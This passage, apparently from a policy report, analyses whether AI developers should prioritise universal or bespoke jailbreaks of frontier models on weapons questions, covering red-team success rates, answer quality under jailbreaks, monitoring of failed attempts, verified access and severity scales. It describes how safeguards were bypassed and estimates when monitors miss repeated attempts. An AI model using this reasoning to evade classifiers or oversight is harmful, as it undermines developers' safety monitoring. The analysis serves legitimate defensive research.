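To measure how hard it is to get a single answer, a tester would assign each red-teamer one question, chosen in advance, and record how long it took to get a complete and correct answer. The tester would also have to count the time spent by those who gave up. Few published tests on weapons questions come close to this design.

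The nearest public example is a demonstration for reporters, described in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI's researchers chose one dangerous question that a model had refused to answer, and got a detailed answer after thousands of automated attempts. This shows that a determined team can sometimes get an answer to a question it chooses, but nobody could estimate the typical effort from one successful press demonstration on one unnamed model.

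Most tests report success rates instead. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. That sounds far easier than AISI's five hours, but the two results may not conflict, because a success rate depends heavily on which questions the testers ask and what they accept as an answer. Developers also dispute what counts as a success. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic denied that one publicised bypass of Fable 5 was a jailbreak of its safeguards.

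A low success rate doesn't guarantee that an attacker will need many attempts either. Anthropic reports that in automated tests, its first classifiers cut the share of successful jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, an attacker would have about even odds of at least one success after 16 attempts. But attempts aren't independent, and some questions may resist every method an attacker knows, however many times he tries. The 4.4% figure is an average over many questions and methods, so it can't show whether an attacker faces such a question.

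Tests that count any success overstate how easily an attacker can get a particular answer, which is the opposite mistake from tests that count a method only if it answers at least six questions out of eight. Suppose a red team tries 100 questions and gets five answered. This shows that the safeguards can be broken, but an expert with one question has only a 5% chance that it is among the five. If he needs three particular answers, his chance of getting them all is well below one in a thousand.

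Reported times have a similar problem when they cover only the people who succeeded. The person who made the one high-risk finding against the January classifiers spent 30 hours on it, but all the participants together spent about 1,736 hours. An attacker who doesn't know in advance whether he is as good as the best participant should expect to need much closer to 1,736 hours. Timm and colleagues avoid this problem by including the cost of failed attempts in their dollar estimates, but those estimates are for universal jailbreaks.

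Scoring is also a problem, because passing an answer that has half the detail of a full one doesn't show whether it includes the fact the expert was missing. If that fact is equally likely to be anywhere in a full answer, an answer that just passes has a 50% chance of containing it, and one that fails with a quarter of the detail still has a 25% chance. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring had difficulty separating general knowledge from information that someone could act on. An answer can pass but be useless to a specialist who already knew everything in it.

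The first bounty allows a crude estimate, made for this reference, of the hours needed per answer. If participants had divided their 4,720 hours equally among the ten questions, each question would have received 472 hours. With four successful reports on the hardest question and 30 on the easiest, each success would have taken about 118 hours on the hardest and 16 on the easiest. Both figures are higher than the ten hours per answer suggested in the forum exchange. Three answers would take roughly 50 to 350 hours, which is still feasible for someone who has already given a year to a project.

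The real figure could lie well outside that range. Participants used the same method on several questions at once, which makes the hours per question hard to separate, and one person could file several successful reports. Answers needed only half the detail to count, and some weak ones passed because the grading was generous. Both the classifiers and the automated tools for attacking them have improved a great deal since then.

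## Whether the attacker can trust the answers, and whether the attempts are noticed

The argument's fifth premise is that an expert who gets past the safeguards can tell whether the answer is right. Most tests of jailbreaks don't address this. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) criticises the usual practice of judging a response mainly by whether it is harmful, and sorts responses into five kinds: rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. An incorrect answer is probably the worst of these for an attacker, since a refusal wastes only one attempt.

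### How much a jailbreak damages the answer

Researchers call the loss of quality the jailbreak tax. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak, counting only the questions the model answers. If a model is normally right 80% of the time and a jailbreak lowers that to 60%, the tax is 25%.

Measuring how much jailbreaks reduce accuracy on real weapons questions is hard, because grading the answers takes rare expertise. Nikolić and colleagues instead made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions with known answers, then tried eight jailbreaks. Some barely reduced accuracy, but the worst cut it by 92% in maths, and a jailbreak's success rate didn't predict the quality of its answers. In one case the model showed all its working but made a mistake at an intermediate step and answered 7 instead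 of 20. Someone who couldn't solve the problem would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

More recent results are less reassuring for developers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers, on five of Anthropic's models. The models answered harmless multiple-choice questions, mainly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it had the maximum time to think.

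Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger models when they compared three sizes of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. The results may differ because some of the earlier attacks reworded the question itself, and even a very capable model can't answer correctly if the rewording drops an important detail. The newer study is the better guide to what an attacker would get today, because it used stronger models and jailbreaks that people had built against real safeguards.

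Zhu and colleagues also tested the automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026. It lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. On the three models that have Anthropic's classifiers, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, recommend that safety cases should not rely on jailbreaks making answers much worse. In May 2025, Anthropic had written that jailbreaks that substantially reduce a model's capabilities are unlikely to help an attacker. That may still be true, but fewer jailbreaks now reduce capabilities that much.

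For an expert with a few knowledge gaps, the kind of question matters more than the average loss. Across all five models, the loss was 12.0% on the questions that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on those that needed the most. For Opus 4.6, it was negligible on four of the five question sets. Preliminary tests on multi-step tasks showed a loss of 40%. An expert who lacks one fact can therefore expect to get it nearly intact, while one who wants help working through a failed experiment may get noticeably poorer answers. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive, since it rests on only five question sets.

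Their figures probably understate the loss for a real attacker. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and reported the one that scored best, which they could identify because they had the correct answers. An attacker doesn't have those answers and may pick a worse way of asking. Also, the strongest attack is a universal jailbreak built by specialists. Nobody seems to have measured answer quality with the sort of bespoke jailbreak that a biologist might put together alone.

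### Why five answers are easier to trust than fifty

Models make mistakes even without a jailbreak, and how much those mistakes hinder an attacker depends on how many answers the attacker needs. If each answer has an independent 90% chance of being right, there is a 59% chance that five answers are all right, but only a 0.5% chance that fifty are. An expert who needs five answers can therefore use a model that would be nearly useless to someone who needed fifty.

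Both figures change if the attacker checks the answers. The table shows the chance that every answer is right if the attacker catches and replaces some of the wrong ones.

| Share of wrong answers he catches | All 5 right | All 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.5% |
| Half | 77% | 8% |
| Nine in ten | 95% | 61% |

Needing fewer answers can make up for being much worse at catching errors. An expert who needs five answers and checks none of them is about as likely to be left with an uncaught error as someone who needs fifty and catches nine out of ten errors.

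The comparison somewhat understates the chances of the attacker who needs fifty answers, because he may notice a mistake when the next step fails and recover from it. The answers also aren't independent. If a model is unreliable across a whole specialism, an expert whose gaps all lie there may get several wrong answers together.

A 90% success rate may also be too high an estimate. The expert asks the model the questions he couldn't answer from papers or colleagues, so they are likely to be hard for the model as well. Specialists did poorly on the difficult biology problems in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and a model can beat them and still be wrong about half the time. If each answer has a 50% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 12.5% for three answers and about 3% for five, so he would have to check them.

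### What an expert can check

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. An expert who has failed at the same step several times can check the model's explanation against every failure he has recorded, and a wrong explanation often won't fit them all. Once he has a possible cause to look up, he may find a paper confirming it that he wouldn't have known to search for. He can also reject an answer that contradicts something basic in his field.

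These checks work worst when the expert's gap lies in a neighbouring field, where he most needs them. He has no record of past failures there to compare the answer with and little sense of what is plausible. The biologists in Esvelt's small study were in this position when false statements from models misled them.

If the attacker can't check an answer on paper, he may have to test it physically. Suppose the model has given him six plausible answers, of which one is right, and each test takes two weeks. If he tests them in random order, he will find the right one after about seven weeks on average. If he knows enough to rule out four wrong answers on paper, the average falls to three weeks. He still has to run tests, and a failed test may not rule out an answer, because he could have carried out the right one badly.

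Tests also expose him in a way that questions to a model don't, because he has to buy more materials and spend longer in the laboratory, and each extra week gives colleagues or suppliers another chance to notice something. The fifth premise therefore holds best for a gap inside his own specialism, where he can check an explanation against what he has already seen. It is doubtful for gaps outside his specialism, which are the ones he is most likely to have.

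### Failed attempts leave a record

An expert may need only a few answers, but he will usually fail many times before he gets each one. The UK AI Security Institute's researchers made thousands of automated attempts to get the single answer in their demonstration for reporters. The developer can examine every failed request.

As an invented example, suppose a bespoke jailbreak takes 250 attempts and the developer's monitoring flags each attempt independently with a probability of 2%. The chance of at least one flag is then 99%. If the probability per attempt is 0.1%, the chance is 22%. But 250 attempts may be too few, since the red-teamers who attacked Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers averaged about 114 an hour and would make that many in little more than two hours. With 3,000 attempts, even a probability of 0.1% gives a 95% chance of at least one flag.

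Independence is a doubtful assumption here too, because most of the attempts will be variations on one idea, and a monitor that misses the first is likely to miss the rest. Suppose half of all attackers use an approach that the monitor flags 4% of the time, and the other half use one that it never flags. The average is still 2% per attempt, but the chance that an attacker gets at least one flag falls from 99% to 50%. More attempts would not raise that chance above 50%, because half of the attackers are never flagged.

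A single flag is also weak evidence, because innocent people get flagged too. The January 2026 classifiers flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, if 100,000 scientists each sent 1,000 requests a year, about 39,000 of them would get at least one flag, and no developer could investigate them all. Only about 17 would get five or more, so a developer that counts flags per person could review everyone who reaches five. An attacker who makes 250 attempts at a 2% flag rate has a 56% chance of reaching five.

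Reviewing requests one at a time can miss a pattern spread over many. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies "stateful" defences, which store each user's past requests and answers, weigh the evidence as it builds up, and block a user without affecting anyone else. Brown and colleagues tested defences with difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that well-guarded models refuse. They consider stateful defences promising but conclude that attackers still have a considerable advantage.

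They also found that, inside a small open model, jailbreak attempts look similar to the plainly harmful requests that models refuse. This suggests that monitors could detect many failed attempts. This defence works only if the developer can link the requests to one person, which is a reason to verify users' identities.

Much of the expert's advantage over the novice comes from needing few answers, but against this kind of defence that advantage is smaller than it looks. An expert who wants five answers and has to find a new jailbreak for each may fail more than a thousand times, while a novice with a working universal jailbreak may send three hundred requests that all succeed.

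### Who acts on a flag

Developers can search for patterns only in conversations that they, or their customers, have kept. Many business customers used to have zero data retention, under which the developer stores nothing after processing a request. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including on other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across several requests. Its example is someone who sends hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, much as a person developing a bespoke jailbreak would.

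By default, Anthropic's employees cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read one if, for instance, the automated systems have flagged it, and a log they cannot alter records each viewing. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless the systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. A month should easily cover the burst of failed attempts that leads to a single jailbreak. When the US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic said that the retention rule had real downsides with customers but allowed it to study and respond to jailbreaks.

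Many customers, especially in regulated industries, did object. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. The customer can keep the stored data in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's automated systems still search it for misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities. The resulting flags go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable 5 with no data retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to their traffic.

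This arrangement changes who would catch an expert misusing a model at work. His employer's security staff know what his job is and can ask him what he was doing. But staff at a bank or a software company may not recognise a dangerous biology question, and an employer that does recognise one might prefer to dismiss him quietly.

OpenAI is trying to avoid the same conflict with customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction separately. Its proposed replacement would look for misuse across related interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the new system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI was still testing it with early customers in August.

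Once an attempt is flagged, the developer can fix the vulnerability. Anthropic aims to do this within days or weeks. A language model generates many variations on the observed attack, and engineers train a classifier to block them. Anthropic reports that this greatly reduces the success of similar attacks and has a smaller effect on different ones. If the company notices an expert's failed attempts early enough, it might block his method before he gets it to work.

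The developer can also ban the account, but the expert keeps any answers he already has. Only the police or another authority could stop him after that, and developers have published little about when they would report a user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post mainly about cybersecurity, promises that the company will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and notify "appropriate government counterparts". The promise neither mentions reporting individual users nor rules it out. A clearer commitment to report users might deter some experts.

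How often anyone follows up a flag can matter as much as how often the monitor raises one. Suppose the expert needs five answers and makes 250 attempts for each, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being flagged. The monitor then has a 71% chance of flagging him at least once. If the developer properly follows up only one flag in ten, the chance that anyone acts is 12%.

### Telling a malicious expert from a legitimate one

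An honest virologist routinely asks about dangerous pathogens. If the monitor flags 2% of her requests and she makes 1,000 in a year, she will get about 20 flags, four times as many as the attacker got from his 250 attempts. Counting flags separates the attacker from the general public and most scientists, but not from the specialists he most resembles. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) similarly notes that sophisticated attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

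Anthropic first responded by blocking almost all biology questions on Fable 5 and passing them to a less capable model. An attacker whose request the classifier catches may therefore still get an answer, but from the less capable model. In August 2026 the company narrowed the block, which reduced the biology requests passed on by about 85% in its tests.

Narrowing what gets blocked should also help detection, because a block is stronger evidence of an attack when fewer innocent people trigger one. If there used to be 100 innocent blocks for each malicious one, there would now be about 15. But Fable 5 still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so many of the innocent people it blocks are professionals in the attacker's own field.

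Verified access is the developers' main way of telling these people apart. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out typical conditions. An organisation must prove its identity and describe research that fits its mission. It must also have controls against misuse by insiders, with a named person in charge of them, and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI can suspend or end the access at any time. Such schemes are growing quickly. OpenAI opened its specialised life-sciences model to eligible organisations worldwide in September (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Anthropic is setting up a programme with the US government for its most capable models, and the first participants have enrolled, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*.

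A verified-access scheme makes an attacker easier to find if he stays outside it. Suppose 10,000 honest specialists and one attacker ask questions that trigger flags. Once 9,000 of the specialists have verified access, the attacker is one of about 1,000 people the developer still has reason to suspect, instead of one of 10,000. If he gets inside, the scheme helps him, because he faces fewer blocks and asks much the same questions as his colleagues. Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 letter attacks, would presumably have passed any check of his identity, employer and research purpose.

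Developers keep monitoring people after verifying them. Anthropic, for example, can switch the classifiers back on for exempt users if it sees misuse or questions outside the scope of the exemption. That scope describes the work the person is supposed to be doing, and the developer has no such description for an ordinary user. An insider whose missing knowledge lies within his approved research would be very hard to notice, but one who needs something from a neighbouring field would have to ask about topics outside his application.

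## Whether universal jailbreaks should still come first

Every developer has a limited number of safeguards engineers, so defending against universal jailbreaks leaves them less time for bespoke ones. Universal jailbreaks should still come first if spending the next month on them would prevent more harm than spending it on bespoke ones.

### Reasons to keep the priority

Novices far outnumber capable experts, who make up fewer than one in a thousand potential attackers in Righetti's model. Once someone posts a universal jailbreak online, any novice can copy it. A bespoke jailbreak would hardly spread even if its inventor published it, because few other people would need an answer to the same question.

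A developer can also realistically aim to have no known universal jailbreaks, but it can't do the same for narrow ones. Anthropic's June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. A team that tried to fix them all would never finish and would struggle to tell whether it was making progress.

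Work on universal jailbreaks may also protect against experts, since better classifiers should hinder bespoke jailbreaks. An expert would use a universal jailbreak if he found one online, so a developer that let them spread would be helping him too.

### Reasons to change it

Experts start much closer to success, so three good answers could raise an expert's chances by more than months of help would raise a novice's. Making universal jailbreaks harder to find may also slow down novices without slowing down experts. In the earlier break-even example, making them ten times harder to find didn't slow down an expert who needed five answers.

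Anthropic says it tried to make any jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to back this up with monitoring. A novice who can find only narrow jailbreaks is held back, but an expert with one question needs only a narrow jailbreak. When Anthropic redeployed the model, it added that narrow harmful jailbreaks are typically of low to moderate severity because their narrowness limits the attacker, but this holds only for attackers who need more than the jailbreak gives them.

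### Comparing the two groups

Invented numbers help to compare these arguments. Suppose there are 100,000 novices and 1,000 experts, and one in a thousand of each group attempts an attack. A universal jailbreak raises a novice's chance of success by 1 percentage point, and bespoke jailbreaks raise an expert's by 5 points.

Then, on average, the 100 novices who try produce one extra successful attack, and the one expert who tries produces 0.05. Novices account for 20 times as much of the added risk, even though the expert's chance of success rises five times as much as each novice's. But if each novice's gain falls to 0.05 percentage points, the two groups contribute equally.

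The result also depends on how often each group attempts an attack and how much harm each successful attack causes. The table sets the harm from one successful novice attack at 1.

| Assumptions | Added harm from novices | Added harm from experts | Novices to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.05 | 20 to 1 |
| Experts ten times as likely to try | 1 | 0.5 | 2 to 1 |
| An expert's success does four times the harm | 1 | 0.2 | 5 to 1 |
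| Both of these changes | 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Novice gain cut to 0.05 points, nothing else changed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 to 1 |
| Novice gain cut, and both changes for experts | 0.05 | 2 | 1 to 40 |

It is hard to say which attempt rate is realistic. Experts may be more willing than novices to try because they expect to succeed, or less willing because they have careers to lose. Estimates of the number of capable attackers are uncertain enough to change these ratios by a factor of ten or more in either direction. An expert's attack would do more harm than a novice's only if the expert attempted something worse than a novice could manage, which is plausible but not certain.

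A developer has most influence over the novice's gain. That gain is 1 point if novices always have access to a working universal jailbreak. If it falls in proportion to the time they have access, it averages 0.05 points when they have access 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year.

Anthropic had predicted that universal jailbreaks would be public on at most one day in every five to ten. At that rate, the novices' average gain would be 0.1 to 0.2 points, and they would still account for two to four times as much added risk as the experts. But by February 2026 the company still knew of no universal jailbreaks. If that record is accurate and continues, and the invented numbers are even roughly right, experts may already account for most of the risk that jailbreaks of Anthropic's models add.

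The case for focusing on bespoke jailbreaks applies only to work beyond what it takes to keep universal jailbreaks rare. Novices gain little because Anthropic's engineers keep finding and fixing universal jailbreaks, and if those engineers switched to bespoke ones, the gain could climb back towards 1 point.

The priority for additional work also depends on how much that work would reduce each group's share of the risk. Suppose each group contributes 0.05. A month of extra work on universal jailbreaks would halve the novices' share and, because better classifiers also hinder experts, cut the experts' share by a fifth, for a total reduction of 0.035. A month of work on single answers would halve the experts' share but leave the novices' share unchanged, for a reduction of 0.025. Universal jailbreaks would therefore still come first until the novices' share fell below 0.03, or about 11 days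 of access a year.

Whether universal jailbreaks should still come first depends on how much defending against one kind of jailbreak also hinders the other, which nobody seems to have measured. If making single answers harder to get also slowed down novices, which is likely, the developer should switch its focus to bespoke jailbreaks sooner.

The right priority also differs between companies. A company whose model Timm and colleagues could break for about $58 has no reason to worry about bespoke jailbreaks yet. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of their results, argues that the security of the whole ecosystem depends heavily on the weakest frontier models attackers can reach. If so, extra work on universal jailbreaks may be most useful at companies that have done little so far.

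### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government acted on a jailbreak that the model's developer called narrow. The case concerned cyber capabilities, not weapons that could cause mass casualties, so it isn't direct evidence of what an expert could do with a few answers about biology. But it shows that a developer and a government can disagree about whether being narrow makes a jailbreak acceptable.

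Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and it went only to a small group of trusted partners. According to CNAS, US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* says that Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the matter with officials.

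On June 12 the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. CNAS notes that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

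The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak. CNAS adds that the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. The government therefore seems to have considered the company's response as well as the jailbreak.

Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said the method was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It thought that if governments recalled models over findings like this, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

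The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls what then existed between the company and the administration "a fragile truce".

In a fuller account on June 30, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had in one case written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. The company had since tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

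Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the finding being minor. But outsiders who have the Amazon report can easily check Anthropic's claim about other models, and the government did lift the controls.

The new classifier blocks the reported technique almost every time and passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic says that when the technique still works, the answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

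During the dispute, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could produce the same output. The first argument is weak, because a narrow jailbreak can still produce one very harmful answer. The second is strong, and would have been just as strong if the jailbreak had been universal. Only the first would apply to an expert attacker's bespoke jailbreak, since he uses it to get an answer he can't find anywhere else.

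AI Frontiers cites the shutdown to argue that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous. That may well be right, but the shutdown is poor evidence for it. It shows that officials were alarmed, and Anthropic says the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

### How severity scales treat a narrow jailbreak

Developers can't retrain their classifiers and take a model offline for every narrow jailbreak, so they need a way to decide which to respond to quickly. Anthropic proposes to use its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for this. It promises to start deploying mitigations for jailbreaks in the most severe class as soon as it has confirmed their severity. A jailbreak with a low score would presumably wait longer for a fix.

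The scale adds up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Anthropic gives the highest capability-gain score to jailbreaks that produce expert-level outputs or significantly speed up domain experts' work, if misuse would have severe consequences. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level.

The gain from a jailbreak depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Getting a model to find the flaw then would have been a serious jailbreak, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

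The other three axes lower the score of an expert's bespoke jailbreak. It works on one question, so it scores nothing for breadth. It takes skilled prompting and many retries, so it scores low for ease of weaponization. It also scores nothing for discoverability, because the expert who found it told nobody.

If each axis runs from 0 to 4, an expert's jailbreak might score 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 5 out of 16. A well-known universal jailbreak that adds only slightly to what attackers can already do might score 1, 4, 4 and 4 on the same axes, for a total of 13.

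Adding the scores can make sense. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last, so adding the scores roughly multiplies the quantities behind them. If ten times as many people can use a jailbreak, the expected harm rises about tenfold, so it is reasonable for a private jailbreak to score lower than a public one.

The low scores for breadth and ease are harder to justify for this attacker. Someone who needs one answer doesn't benefit from a jailbreak that also unlocks a hundred others, and after a year of work on a project he can tolerate many retries. The total score therefore underrates his jailbreak.

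The total sets only a minimum level, though, and the draft lets assessors raise the level for a single severe output, which partly corrects for this. But they have to notice that the output is severe. The draft's example is a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, which a security engineer would recognise at once. In biology, the answer that gets a specialist past his last obstacle might look like a minor technical detail to anyone who didn't know where he was stuck.

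CNAS proposes that the US government assess jailbreaks on four axes. These overlap with Anthropic's, but CNAS leaves out ease of use and adds depth, which is whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | An expert's bespoke jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | High |
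| How many requests it works on | Breadth | Universality | Lowest |
| How long an interaction it survives | None | Depth | Low, because one exchange is enough |
| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | None | Low |
| How many people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Lowest |

The expert's jailbreak is also high on one of the CNAS axes and low on the other three. CNAS gives no formula for combining the axes and says only that a higher risk should bring a stronger and faster response. One official could therefore treat a dangerous enough answer as decisive, while another could dismiss the same jailbreak because it is low on most axes.

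The main development since July is the Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, an industry version of Anthropic's scale. The Forum, which Anthropic helped to found, released version 1.0 in November 2026. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes it as a way to rank successful cyber jailbreaks, with four factors that closely match Anthropic's. The Forum invited comments until December 21 and, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, advises against relying on it until then.

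Tom's Hardware reports that each factor runs from 0 to 3 and that capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. The ceiling stops a jailbreak that offers nothing new from earning a high rating just because it is popular and easy to use. If the floor works as described, it should help with the expert's case, because a jailbreak with a large capability gain can't fall to the bottom of the scale just for being narrow, and assessors no longer have to use discretion to prevent that.

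Under the framework, a jailbreak still scores zero for scope if it works on only one action or target and can't be adapted to others. It also scores zero for ease of deployment if a knowledgeable person has to steer the model throughout. The expert's jailbreak could score zero on both, so its total would be low unless the floor is high.

Anthropic's scale and the Forum's both cover only cybersecurity. Assessors for a biology version would need to know what specialists can already learn from the literature and the best open-weight models, because they would have to judge capability gain against that baseline. All of these schemes also rate only jailbreaks that somebody has reported, and an expert attacker won't report his. Scoring narrow jailbreaks higher would therefore help only when a friendly researcher finds and reports the same weakness first.

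### Making each answer cost more

Some defences work the same way whether or not a jailbreak is universal. The most direct is to make each answer harder to get. For example, a developer could pay bounty hunters for one complete answer to a hard question, rather than mainly for methods that get answers to most of a list of questions.

To know whether this was working, the developer would need a measure that doesn't depend on how broadly a jailbreak works. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, comes closer than most. For 54 models, it reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. In November 2026, the figure for chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, it was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

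If attempts were independent and the attacker's question were an average one, he would need about 18 attempts on average to get a chemical answer from Gemini 4 Neon and about 71 to get one from GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference alone would not stop a patient expert, but it would give GPT-6.2 Astra's developer about four times as many failed attempts to notice.

An attacker can avoid the extra work if a less protected model can answer the question. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete working exploits by itself, and its weights are public. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against the protected Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor,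 and their results don't show how capable GLM-5.3 is in biology. Still, Anthropic's safeguards make no difference for any question that such a model can answer.

Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes as a shared minimum made up entirely of defences that developers already use. If the companies with the weakest safeguards adopted it, both kinds of jailbreak should become harder to find on their models. The standard would do little about open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

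### Verified access and withholding capabilities

A developer can refuse almost every question in a sensitive specialism if the people who work in it can still get answers through verified access. An attacker without that access then has to get past a much broader block, even if he has only a few questions.

The benefit depends heavily on how many dangerous experts would pass the vetting. Suppose that 30% of the 1,000 experts in the earlier example could get verified access, and that a wide block stops 80% of the others from getting their answers. Then 300 verified experts and 140 of the others could still get answers, 56% fewer than without the block. If 60% could pass the vetting, the number would fall by only 32%. Even a perfect block would then stop only 40% of the experts, and the developer would do better to improve its vetting and its monitoring of verified users.

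A developer can also withhold a capability from nearly everyone, which leaves less for a jailbreak to unlock. Fable 5 is a partial example, because it still passes questions on subjects such as virology to a less capable model. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that Anthropic's tests had found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift through capabilities that are hard to get elsewhere. This finding is close to the expert argument's premise that the model is the attacker's best source.

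But Fable 5 uses classifiers to withhold dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the public model is the same underlying model that trusted partners use with some safeguards lifted. The model therefore still has the knowledge, and a bespoke jailbreak that got past the classifiers could extract it. A limited release is much safer because an attacker can't jailbreak a model he has no access to, but it also denies the model to many honest researchers.

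A limited release works only until someone else releases a comparable model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted partners because it could build exploits. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. Defenders had used the delay to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

The same delay might help defenders less in biology. An expert who has been stuck on one step for a year can probably wait another five months. Defenders can often fix a software flaw within days, but new vaccines and better systems for detecting outbreaks usually take much longer.

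### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The expert may need materials as well as knowledge, which qualifies the premise that he can already do most of the work. These checks work regardless of how many answers he needed or whether he got them from an open-weight model, a colleague or a library.

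Screening DNA orders does nothing to stop chemical attacks, or biological attacks that don't require ordered DNA. Its effectiveness also depends on how many companies screen their orders and how carefully they do it. A scientist at a well-known institution will look like an ordinary customer, so identity checks probably hinder experts less than novices, while checks on the sequence itself apply to both.

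Suppose 60% of attempts need ordered DNA and screening stops half of those. Screening would then prevent 30% of successful attacks in both groups. In the starting example, that removes 0.3 of the novices' added harm and 0.015 of the experts'. If the developer has already cut the novices' added harm to 0.05, screening removes 0.03 in total, slightly more than the hypothetical month of work on single answers did.

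Screening also reduces the risk from people who would have succeeded without any AI model, which no defence against jailbreaks can do. Righetti's estimates imply that experts account for about three-quarters of that risk. DNA companies and their regulators would do most of the work, so AI developers wouldn't have to take engineers away from defending against universal jailbreaks.
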